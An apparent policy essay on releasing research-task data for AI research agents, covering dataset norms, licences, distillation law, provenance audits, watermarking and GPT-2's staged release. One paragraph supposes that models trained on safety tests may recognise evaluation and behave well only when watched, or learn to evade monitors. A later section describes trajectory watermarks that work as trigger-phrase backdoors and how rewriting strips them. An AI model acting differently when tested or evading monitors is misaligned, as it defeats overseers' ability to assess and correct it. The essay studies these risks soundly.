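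Their agents seem to have needed good tests more than large amounts of data. About 74% of the methods used the target model's own outputs for training, and larger training sets did not give better scores. Access to earlier research may have mattered more than the amount of data. On sycophancy, agents given the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents without it, though the researchers ran each version only once. For this kind of work, a modest collection of carefully checked environments could help safety researchers more than a huge set of trajectories.

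The effect of a release also depends on what data teams can already get. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make tasks about training speed, and probably weaker ones to make tasks about finding hidden misbehaviour. A public collection of misbehaviour tasks would therefore add more to what safety teams already have than to what capability teams have, even if both kinds of task taught the same general skills.

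The label on a task is not a reliable guide to who benefits, however:

- **Evaluation.** A test for deception mostly helps safety. A test of how well an agent does AI research can also serve as the grader for training a better research agent.
- **Interpretability.** Goodfire's methods for tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples might also show a capability team which examples teach a useful skill.
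- **Replication.** Reproducing a claimed safety fix helps people avoid relying on one that doesn't work. Reproducing a faster training method gives everyone a faster training method.
- **Training speed.** Safety researchers also save money when experiments run faster, but developers who spend billions on training save far more.

Safety data can also cause harm. A model that trains on many published safety tests may learn to recognise when someone is testing it, and behave well only during the test. For this reason, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being evaluated. Publishing detailed records of how monitors catch cheating agents might similarly teach later models how to avoid being caught.

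A fairly simple experiment would help answer this question. Researchers could train one copy of a model on safety tasks and another on the same number of training-speed tasks, then test both on unseen tasks of each kind. If the two copies did about equally well on both kinds, the choice of topic would matter little for training agents. If each did much better on its own topic, a developer could favour safety by choosing what to publish. Chen and colleagues' environments could supply half of the tasks, though their study used a finished model rather than training agents on them.

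Until someone runs that experiment, there is a stronger case for making more safety tasks than for expecting a mixed release to favour safety. Sandberg points out that a beneficial project needs only one willing funder, even if everyone else misjudges it. Likewise, if many developers hold similar data and each decides alone whether to release it, a harmful release needs only one developer who underestimates the risk.

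## What do present dataset norms and laws ask of someone releasing data?

If a single developer can do harm by underestimating the risk of a release, shared rules might catch the mistake. Current rules mostly require developers to describe their data well. Hardly any require them to consider how much the data would speed up AI research, and some push researchers to publish.

### Documentation and licences

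The basic document is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. In a datasheet, the creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The dataset card, common on Hugging Face, is usually a shorter version on the download page.

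Some venues also ask for this information in machine-readable form. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a file in a format called Croissant with every new dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets track. In 2026 it added "responsible AI" fields to the requirement. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) presents these fields as a way to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. Under the NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines, authors must describe the data's limits, biases, personal information, validated uses, sources and possible social effects, including misuse, and state whether any of the data is synthetic. Leaving these fields out can be grounds for rejection.

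The social effects field is a natural place to discuss faster AI research, but authors only have to describe a risk, and one bland sentence would probably be enough.

Some of the most useful research-task data is also exempt from the requirement, because an executable environment does not count as a dataset. The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers welcomes reinforcement learning environments and data generators, and authors whose main contribution is such a tool must submit the code and make it public if the paper is accepted. Someone who submits a task generator must therefore publish the code that can produce the most new training data, but does not have to fill in the field about misuse. Such tools are already ordinary contributions to the conference. In 2025 the track accepted *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training and testing machine learning agents.

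A releaser also needs a licence, and research tasks often inherit conditions from the data they contain. The datasets that Cai and colleagues used carry more than a dozen different licences. One, CC-BY-NC-SA, forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the same licence. Another, CC-BY-NC-ND, forbids sharing adapted versions at all. A releaser can avoid some of these problems by pointing to the original dataset instead of including a copy.

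The releaser could write a licence that forbids particular uses, such as training a frontier research agent. The NeurIPS code of ethics encourages authors to state intended uses and limits in their licences. A licence that forbids particular uses would not be open source in the usual sense, which rules out restrictions on the field of use. It would also be hard to enforce, since companies train their models in private.

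### The safeguards question

NeurIPS authors must also attach a checklist to their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes it as yes/no questions about reproducibility, transparency and ethics. The organisers drew on datasheets and model cards, which are similar documents for models, when they introduced the checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). The main computational linguistics conferences have a comparable checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed copies would appear alongside accepted papers.

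One question NeurIPS authors must answer is whether they describe safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. Authors who think their paper poses no such risk can mark the question as not applicable.

Cai and colleagues did so in the August 2026 version of their paper on ML-AutoResearch. Elsewhere in the checklist, they answered that they had not released their data or code and had not finished documenting the new tasks and trajectories. They do not seem to have released the data or code since. Without a release, there is little for safeguards to protect, but the reason they gave was that the paper released no high-risk generative models or scraped datasets. That reason would still hold if they published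 all 17,000 of their filtered trajectories, which are neither.

They take the risks more seriously in their appendix, where they warn that malicious people could use an agent that writes and optimises machine learning code to quickly build harmful AI systems for surveillance, deepfakes or cyberattacks. Their main mitigation was to run the agents in an isolated environment without internet access. This protects other computers during the experiments, but it would not limit what someone did with a model trained on the data.

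*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the risk. Its benchmark, Curation-Bench, tests whether coding agents can choose good training data. An agent inspects a pool of examples, writes a script to select some, sees how well a fixed model performs after training on them, and revises the script. Claude Code had to pick 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a model that answers questions about images. After ten rounds it reached an average score of 33.7, compared with 31.9 for random selection and 37.1 for training on the whole pool. When the researchers made it adapt a published method in every round, its best score rose to 34.9.

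The release consists of the benchmark software, the prompts, logs of the agents' work and lists of the examples they selected. Kang and colleagues judged the misuse risk "modest" because the release offers no new offensive capability, uses datasets that are already public, and mainly contributes a way to study agents. They also warned that the same methods could speed up the development of models for disinformation, targeted persuasion or surveillance, and that the prompts that turn published methods into working code would make this easier for anyone. They recommended that people review any dataset selected by an agent before using it.

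This answer is much more useful than "not applicable" because a reader can disagree with it. For example, the point about public datasets is weak. The agents got more out of data that everyone already had, so the original data being public is little evidence of how much the selection methods add.

### Why a general speed-up falls outside

The NeurIPS code of ethics lists the harms that authors should consider: physical injury, security holes, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, environmental damage, violations of human rights, and bias. For most of these, one can identify a use of the technology and the people it would hurt. Any harm from faster AI research would be less direct, because it depends on what many developers build later and on whether safety work keeps up.

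The checklist's guidance on broader impacts says authors should discuss a harmful application if there is a direct path to it, but they do not need to point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. This comes close to explicitly covering data that makes research agents better at machine learning in general, which is a similarly generic improvement.

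The exemption makes sense for most papers, since otherwise every paper on faster training would need the same paragraph about deepfakes. But it also lets authors follow the guidance without estimating how much their data would accelerate AI research. Acceleration is arguably one of the "side effects" mentioned in the code of ethics' safety clause, but the code's clause on controlled release covers only models.

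In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2026) says a training dataset fits the track only if its authors show that it improves results on some evaluation. They therefore have to measure uplift, but they present it as evidence of the dataset's value, and a large uplift presumably helps the paper.

According to the same page, authors may restrict access to data only when this is necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical records. Even then, the approval process must be quick, open to a large section of the public, and likely to last for many years. Authors who restrict access for other reasons risk rejection without review. A developer might argue that vetting the recipients of research trajectories serves the public good, but a process strict enough to keep out rival labs would probably not be open enough for NeurIPS. The developer could submit to the main track instead, where reviewers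 cannot reject a paper for withholding code unless the code is central to its contribution.

### Keeping tests out of training

AI researchers have one well-established norm that limits how people use public data. People who release evaluation sets often ask developers not to train on them, because a model that has seen the answers gets a misleading score. Many add a canary, a marker that developers can search for to filter the files out. Some also keep part of the evaluation set private, which NeurIPS allows as long as the public part is the main contribution.

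People who build training data help to maintain the norm by checking for overlap with test material. Cai and colleagues compared their 555 tasks with those in their two main benchmarks and found no shared sequences of eight words. Only six tasks scored above 0.6 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and these supplied less than 0.9% of the training examples. Curation-Bench's software checks every selected dataset for overlap with the test questions before training begins.

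Developers follow this norm partly because they want to know how good their models really are. It wouldn't work for a training set, because asking everyone to keep the data out of training would defeat the purpose of publishing it. The releaser would have to ask that only some people, such as safety researchers, train on it, and everyone else would gain by ignoring the request.

Environments complicate this because the same task can train one agent and test another. A developer can publish most of a collection for training and reserve the rest as a test. The norm then protects the reserved tasks but doesn't slow down people training on the published ones.

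### Terms on model outputs

If a closed model wrote the data, the releaser also has to consider the provider's terms of use. OpenAI's terms have for years forbidden customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have had similar clauses. The wording varies by provider and over time, so a releaser needs to check the terms that applied when the model produced the data.

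It is often unclear what counts as competing. Cai and colleagues include OpenAI's terms in their list of licences and note that they redistribute no model weights, but this does not settle whether training Qwen on GPT-5's trajectories is allowed. A student model with 4 billion parameters that performs far worse than GPT-5 is hardly a rival to it, but a commercial research agent that a company built with the same trajectories might well be.

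Switching to an open-weight teacher solves only part of the problem. Qwen3-32B's licence places no such limit on its outputs, so the trajectories it generated for ML-AutoResearch are easier to share, but GPT-5 still generated the tasks. The Replica tasks involve two other providers, Google and Anthropic. A developer who wants to avoid these terms altogether would have to replace the closed models at every step.

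The terms also do little to control the data once it is public. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who downloads the trajectories from a public site may have no obligation to the provider. Copyright would not help the provider much in the United States, where a work needs a human author. The provider can close the releaser's account or sue for breach of contract, but it cannot easily remove the data from circulation.

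By 2026, unauthorised distillation had become a national policy issue in the United States, mainly because Chinese companies were training on the outputs of American models. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping this could add about seven months to a US lead of roughly eight months. It recommends tighter chip controls, partly because a small student model learns less from a large teacher. It also recommends that CAISI develop shared guidelines for safeguards and that companies receive antitrust protection when they exchange information about those responsible.

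A bill in Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would provide that protection. IFP thinks the draft is too weak because a company could use the protection only as a defence after being sued, and probably only after an expensive exchange of evidence. This might discourage companies from sharing information.

Measures like these are meant to stop developers from collecting outputs directly from a company's models. Someone who downloads a public set of trajectories gets the outputs without querying those models, so the company has no suspicious account to detect. A few thousand trajectories are probably a minor loss to a frontier company. Still, as the campaign grows, providers may become less tolerant of researchers who publish large collections of their models' outputs.

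### What the law requires

Copyright and privacy law apply to research-task data as they do to any other data. Laws written for AI mostly regulate model developers. The table shows how four of these laws, and US export rules, treat training data.

| Law | Who has to comply | Training data | Open release of a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, the training-data transparency act | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Demands disclosure | Not restricted |
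| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU | Demands disclosure | Not restricted |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Silent | Not restricted |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Silent | Not restricted |
| US export rules | Anyone exporting controlled goods, software or technology | No disclosure; may restrict private sharing | Generally exempt, as published information |

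Under AB 2013, developers have to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train their models. The summary covers the sources, the rough amount and type of data, any copyrighted or personal material, and the use of synthetic data. Fine-tuning counts as training. A university group that publishes a set of trajectories doesn't have to post a summary unless it also offers the public a model trained on them.

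The EU requires a similar public summary from model providers, including providers of open-source models. The summary follows a template from the European Commission's AI Office that covers synthetic data and every stage of training. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model will rarely have to write one, because the Commission generally treats them as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Providers have to name their main data collections, but a few thousand research trajectories might be too small to count as one, so a frontier company's summary may not reveal that it trained on a released dataset.

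SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from frontier models by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A frontier company could cover dataset releases in its framework, but neither law requires this. Neither law would normally apply to an academic group or small start-up that releases research-task data.

Export rules can cover technical information as well as physical goods, but they generally exempt information that anyone can obtain without restriction. This can make an open release legally simpler than a restricted one. If a developer shares environments only with approved researchers, the data does not count as published, and they may have to check whether any recipient is in an embargoed country or on a restricted list. Even then, most research-task data would probably not need an export licence for most destinations.

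Governments could write stricter rules. The US government has already restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. But IFP thinks policy can durably shape access to computing power, but not to training data or algorithms. Its proposals for extending the US lead therefore focus on chips, electricity, model weights and distillation, and none would restrict the publication of datasets.

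### Does "open source AI" include the data?

Many developers want to call their models open source, so the meaning of the term affects what they publish. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, adopted a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must provide its code and weights. The developer does not have to provide all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, and must explain where to get the parts that are public or for sale.

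Supporters of this compromise point out that developers often cannot legally share medical records or copyrighted text, and that a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on them. Critics reply that nobody can fully study or modify a model without its data. One commenter in *Training data access*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that the definition should follow from the basic freedoms, and that open source AI may not suit systems whose developers cannot open their data.

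Safety researchers' experience supports the critics on this point. Goodfire's researchers, and Rosser and Lee, could not have done their experiments with only a description of the data. The privacy argument is also weaker for research-task data, because models often generate it and it rarely contains anything like medical records. Contract terms, competition and the risk of speeding up other labs are more likely reasons for a developer to withhold it.

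Under the current definition, such a developer can keep its trajectories private and still call its research agent open source, but it has to explain how it made them in enough detail for others to build an equivalent agent. If a pipeline generated the tasks, giving that explanation comes close to publishing the pipeline.

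## Can anyone trace where the data came from and which models used it?

Licences, terms on model outputs and disclosure rules all depend on someone being able to check where a dataset came from and which developers trained models on it after its release. A dataset's provenance is the documented origin of its contents: the papers, code and source datasets behind it, their licences, and the models that wrote the tasks, trajectories and grades. Tracing provenance mostly depends on good records. Identifying the models trained on the data is a statistical problem, and for many models outsiders can't solve it.

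### What the audits found

For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), lawyers and machine learning researchers traced the origins of 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. They found that more than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. When Hugging Face did show a licence, the auditors put it in a different category of permitted use 66% of the time, and the site's label was often more permissive than the dataset's author had intended. The auditors cut the unspecified share from 72% to 30% by searching papers and repositories by hand. Much of the missing licence information therefore existed, but users would have had to search for it.

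Later audits covered far more material and found similar problems. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, its developers replaced the model's restrictive terms with a permissive licence. Most permissive licences require a copy of the licence text and a copyright notice, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 2.3% of 1,015 permissively labelled datasets had both. An auditor who starts from a model usually cannot trace its training data, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare that data in their metadata, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

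*OpenDataArena* (2025) describes most new post-training datasets as reworkings of older ones. In *Tracing the Roots* (2026), Li, Shang and colleagues used language model agents to trace these sources, starting with 83 popular datasets. The agents read each dataset's download page, papers and blog posts, recorded its sources with supporting evidence, then did the same for every source they found. People checked the doubtful links. The search ended with 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

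The map exposed mistakes that the datasets' makers had probably not noticed. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics collection, contains about 38% of the problems in the Omni-Math test. Its makers never added that test, but at least one of their sources had. Another collection, open-instruct-v1, includes the same source more than once, and 46% of it is redundant. Someone who builds research tasks from public collections could republish test answers or restricted data in the same way. A map like this shows only the links that somebody wrote down, so it presumably misses others.

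### The chain behind one research-task dataset

ML-AutoResearch is a fairly simple case because its tasks came from one model and one website. The table shows its parts and the terms Cai and colleagues list for them.

| Part | Where it came from | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and task descriptions | GPT-5 | OpenAI's terms |
| Source data | Public datasets on Hugging Face | 13 licences or combinations, two of them non-commercial |
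| Starter code and graders | GPT-5, which saw sample rows of the source data | OpenAI's terms |
| Task format and agent tools | MLGym and SWE-agent, two open-source projects | Each project's licence |
| Main trajectories | GPT-5 | OpenAI's terms |
| Trajectories for later experiments | GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B | OpenAI's terms and Qwen's licences |

The licence table in the paper's appendix groups all the source datasets without showing which licence each one carries. A company that wanted only the tasks it could use commercially would have to trace the source of all 555 itself. If the licence names came from Hugging Face's labels, some are probably wrong.

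A releaser can link to the source data instead of including it, but an agent that prints a few rows to inspect them copies those rows into its trajectory. Anyone who publishes the trajectory also publishes the rows, under whatever licence applies to them.

In some collections, the record of where the data came from also has to cover the scores. In Replica, GPT-5.5 assigns the scores using rubrics that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, so a model trained on them learns partly from the judgement of both. If someone later finds a flaw in either model, users will need to know which scores it affected.

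Recording all this is much easier while the data is being made. Curation-Bench, the software that Kang and colleagues built to test data-selecting agents, saves the selection script, a list of the chosen examples, the contamination check, the training output and the scores from every round. It stores them under a commit hash, an identifier computed from the contents, so later changes to the files would be detectable. Anyone releasing research tasks could do the same for each task, and also record the source dataset's version and licence and the exact model that produced each generated part.

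### Four ways to test a model

Once the data is public, whoever released it can no longer see who uses it and has to look for traces of it in models. There are four main ways to do this, and most need token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to each successive word fragment of a given text.

| Method | What it tests | Access to the model | Preparation before release |
|---|---|---|---|
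| Canary | Whether the model knows a planted random string | Token probabilities, or ordinary answers if it recites the string | Plant the string |
| Membership inference | Whether one text was in the training data | Usually token probabilities | None |
| Dataset inference | Whether a whole collection was in the training data | Token probabilities, ordinary answers or fine-tuning access, depending on the version | Some versions need similar data held back |
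| Statistical watermark | Whether the model favours choices that the releaser made at random | Token probabilities, or a record of the agent's actions | Make the random choices and keep the key |

Test makers put canaries, which are unique strings, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A canary can also provide evidence that a model was trained on the data containing it. Suppose the releaser plants one random string in the data and keeps 999 others, generated the same way, private. A model that wasn't trained on the data would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of rating the planted string more likely than all the others. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) explains that the string has to be random so that the tester can compare it with other strings that were equally likely to be chosen.

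But a developer who wants to hide its use of the data can find the string and delete it. Subtler marks can damage the data. One method replaces letters with characters that look identical to people but not to a computer. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) reports that marking a trivia test this way lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 67.2 to 46.0.

**Membership inference** tests whether a model trained on a given text. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, so the tester computes a score from those probabilities and answers yes if it passes a threshold. Zlib, one of the simplest methods, also considers how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it.

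*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent comparison, tested 18 methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. It matched text that Ai2 had used to train its OLMo 2 models with similar text that Ai2 had not used. It measured each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best methods, including Zlib, one of the oldest, reached only 0.68.

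The scores behind this average varied widely by kind of data. The better methods averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. Some methods were almost perfect on one set of school mathematics problems when the model had 32 billion parameters. Research tasks are also purpose-built and follow a fixed format, so they might be easy to detect too. But scores were only about 0.6 on computer code and 0.50 on one set of preference data, and the benchmark includes no agent trajectories.

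Even a high score would not prove much. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone claiming a model used their data must show how rarely the test flags a model that did not. That would take copies of the model trained without the data, which nobody outside the company can make. Many earlier studies also used newer text as the sample the model had not trained on, so a method could score well just by recognising the date. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing text used before a saved checkpoint with text used after it in the same training run. This is a good way to evaluate the methods, but it requires a model with public checkpoints and training data that is already known.

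**Dataset inference** tests for training on a whole collection, where the faint signals from each text can add up. It usually compares the probabilities a model assigns to the published texts with those it assigns to similar texts it can't have seen. Rastogi and colleagues tried this on a model they had deliberately trained on four test sets. The method detected two of the four when the comparison texts were unseen questions from the same tests, and none when they were rewordings of the published questions.

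Newer versions work without token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes training several reference models on the dataset, keeping copies not trained on it, and checking which group the suspect model's answers resemble more. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the dataset and measuring how much its answers to the rest change. This method requires fine-tuning access, which some companies sell for their models.

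These comparisons are particularly difficult with research-task data because many collections come from the same few teacher models. A model trained on somebody else's GPT-5 trajectories might well answer like one trained on ML-AutoResearch, so a convincing test would also need reference models trained on those other trajectories.

### A worked example of a watermark

A statistical watermark avoids the false accusation problem because the releaser creates the randomness. For example, the releaser could write each item in a 200-item dataset in two equivalent wordings, then toss a coin for each item to choose which wording to publish and which to keep private. Later, the releaser checks which wording in each pair a suspect model assigns a higher probability.

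A model that never saw the data may have strong tastes in wording, but those tastes have nothing to do with the coin. It should favour the published wording about 100 times, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

A count of 130 would be 30 / 7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above what chance predicts, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

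A test with 200 items can reliably detect only a fairly strong training effect. A model that favours the published wording 55% of the time would do so on 110 items on average, which is only 1.4 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance and too small a difference to prove that it trained on the data. At that rate, the releaser would need about 1,800 items to expect a result as strong as the one above.

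The releaser should also deposit the list of coin tosses with someone trustworthy before publication. Otherwise a sceptic could say that the releaser chose the "published" wordings after seeing the model's answers. A positive result shows only that the text reached the model, since the developer may have got it through another collection without knowing its origin, as Caco-1.3M's makers got the Omni-Math problems.

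STAMP, the method that Rastogi and colleagues developed, is a more sensitive version of this test. A language model rewrites each item several times. Each time, a different secret key nudges it towards certain words, which leaves a faint pattern. The releaser publishes one version. For each item, the tester then calculates

*d* = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions,

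where perplexity measures how surprising the model finds a text. If the average *d* is well below zero, the model finds the published versions suspiciously familiar.

The researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens of text that included four marked test sets. Each set appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The test detected all four, with *p*-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007, while membership inference on the same model was no better than guessing. About 600 items were enough for a clear result, and the test raised no false alarms on models that had not seen the data. The rewording also did little damage. The model that had dropped to 46.0 on the trivia test scored 65.9 on the STAMP version.

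### Marking what an agent does

The wording of a research task is a poor place for a mark meant to show which models used the data. When developers fine-tune a model on trajectories, they usually train it to predict only the agent's own output, not the task description or the computer's replies. The mark therefore has to be in what the agent writes or does.

In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) put the watermark in the agent's actions. They picked 5% of the trajectories in a dataset and added a harmless extra step to each, along with a fixed sentence in the user's request. In one version, the agent lists the folder's contents after it creates a file. A model trained on the data learns to take the extra step when the sentence is present. The tester gives the suspect agent tasks with and without the sentence and compares how often it takes the step. The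 tester needs to see what the agent does but doesn't need token probabilities, and a one-sentence summary of each action was enough.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average detection AUC was 0.94 across mathematics, web search and software tasks. The marks barely affected performance. On the software benchmark, the trained model solved 13.0% of problems without marks and 12.3% or 12.7% with them, depending on the kind of mark. Larger models learned the habit better, and detection on software tasks went from close to guessing at 3 billion parameters to strong at 14 billion.

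Meng and colleagues also tried to remove the marks by having another model rewrite the trajectories. On software tasks, the AUC for the folder-listing mark fell from 0.94 to 0.56, which is nearly useless, though a simpler mark survived. Rewriting can also spoil the data, and in one mathematics experiment it cut the trained model's success rate from 75% to 52%. Further training on unmarked trajectories barely weakened the mark until they numbered more than about 60% of the original dataset. A large developer would probably use far more than that, though the tester can partly make up for a weaker mark by asking the model more questions.

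This watermark is technically a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. That is awkward in data meant for safety research, because someone who trains a model on it to study how research agents misbehave would get a planted behaviour along with the natural ones. The releaser could warn users that the data contains a watermark, but that would also prompt a careless developer to look for it.

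Other watermarks identify the trajectory file itself. *TrajMark* (2026) presents one that hides an owner's identity in the agent's choices about reading files, and adds seals that show which part of a record someone has altered. Users can therefore check whether a copied trajectory is genuine. But releasing many marked trajectories openly could make the marks easier to forge. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that someone who studies many of them may learn enough to produce new ones that appear to come from the same owner.

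### What the tests miss

All these tests look for traces of particular text or actions, but a developer can benefit from the data without keeping those traces. It could train a private model on the trajectories, have that model solve new tasks, and train its product on the solutions. This would transfer much of the skill but probably few of the traces.

Trajectories are also the easiest of the artefacts to mark. Environments are harder to trace, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate anything the releaser wrote. A developer could train on published environments for months and leave little evidence for a tester to find. Pipeline code is harder still to trace, because its user trains on new tasks the releaser has never seen.

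The models that matter most for the speed of AI research are the hardest to test. Outsiders can't query a research agent that a company uses only internally. Companies that sell access often withhold token probabilities, which rules out STAMP and most membership inference. A negative result therefore can't show that a developer didn't use the data.

### What tracing is good for

Good provenance records let people credit a dataset's makers, respect its licences and avoid training on test questions. They also let users find and remove affected tasks when someone discovers a faulty grader. None of this requires access to anyone's model, and keeping the records takes little effort if the releaser starts early.

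Watermarks can support a licence claim against a developer whose model outsiders can test. They could also help measure how widely a dataset is used. A year after release, the releaser could test 100 popular open-weight models for the watermark. If each test had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of even one false alarm would be about 1 in 1,000. The number of models that tested positive would be a minimum, because the tests would miss private models and developers who had removed the watermarks. It would still be better evidence of use than download figures, and it would help the releaser judge who might use the next dataset.

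Marks are more useful when the releaser gives the data only to approved people, because each person can get a slightly different copy, whereas everyone downloads the same file in an open release. If twenty items each have two possible wordings, the releaser can make more than a million distinct copies. A leaked file would then identify the person who received it, unless several recipients had compared and mixed their copies.

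Tracing released data cannot recall it. A test can detect the data's use only after a model has been trained on it, and by then the developer has already benefited. A successful licence claim might bring compensation or take a product off the market, but it would not remove the remaining copies of the data or undo any research in which the developer had already used the model to design a better one.

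## What do staged model release and pathogen data controls teach?

Nobody can recall a dataset once it is public, so a developer who wants any control over it has to arrange that before release. Since 2019, AI companies have tried to keep similar control over models by releasing them in stages. More recently, biosecurity researchers have proposed controls on data from which AI systems could learn about dangerous viruses. Research-task data is harder to control than either models or virus data.

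### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. Researchers normally published such models in full, but OpenAI published only a paper, some code and a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data, text from 8 million web pages.

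OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI expected other groups to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the risks. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, found that OpenAI staff also wanted to change how the field publishes its work before the change became urgent, and that GPT-2 was a chance to practise.

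In May, OpenAI began calling its approach a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the episode, explains that the time between stages let OpenAI analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Stage in 2019 | Largest public version | Also released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text | Others could probably reproduce the full model |
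| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and part of the training text | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement for others to reuse | More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Four outside research groups studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Another research group showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. Detectors caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a practical system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

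OpenAI might have learned much of this without publishing anything, because the outside groups had private access. The public stages mainly let it watch for real misuse, though OpenAI acknowledged in November that it could not be aware of every threat. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered both the stages and the partnerships worth repeating.

### The objections

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to the decision as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse released models.

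The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI in more detail. It objected that OpenAI had published a list of general dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had shown the full model to journalists while academics could not study it. EFF also worried that other companies would treat the decision as permission to publish less. It wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult outside experts before making such decisions.

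EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the release as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that term means a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. GPT-2 had no equivalent of the software maker, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. The later stages of the release partly addressed the complaint about the missing date. OpenAI's partnerships also gave some academics access, but only on OpenAI's terms.

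### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Several companies, including Hugging Face and NVIDIA, held back similar models. Some did so out of respect for OpenAI or to avoid bad publicity, even when they doubted the danger. Companies could coordinate more easily than universities because their managers can forbid staff to publish.

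A developer that withholds its own model can't stop other groups from building theirs. A team from the University of Washington and Ai2 built Grover, a model specifically for generating fake news, in about two months. The team initially withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author told Shevlane that he checked applicants by Googling their names.

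Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours trying to reproduce GPT-2 with roughly $43,000 of free computing power from Google, and he planned to publish the result. OpenAI staff explained the risks to him but didn't change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him that AI developers should be able to take their time on safety without others undercutting them. Leahy kept his model private, though it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

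In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model that nearly matched the full GPT-2. Google had given them computing power, but one of the students thought a patient person could have built such a model for under $10,000. Withholding the training data had done little to protect GPT-2, because anyone could collect similar text from the web.

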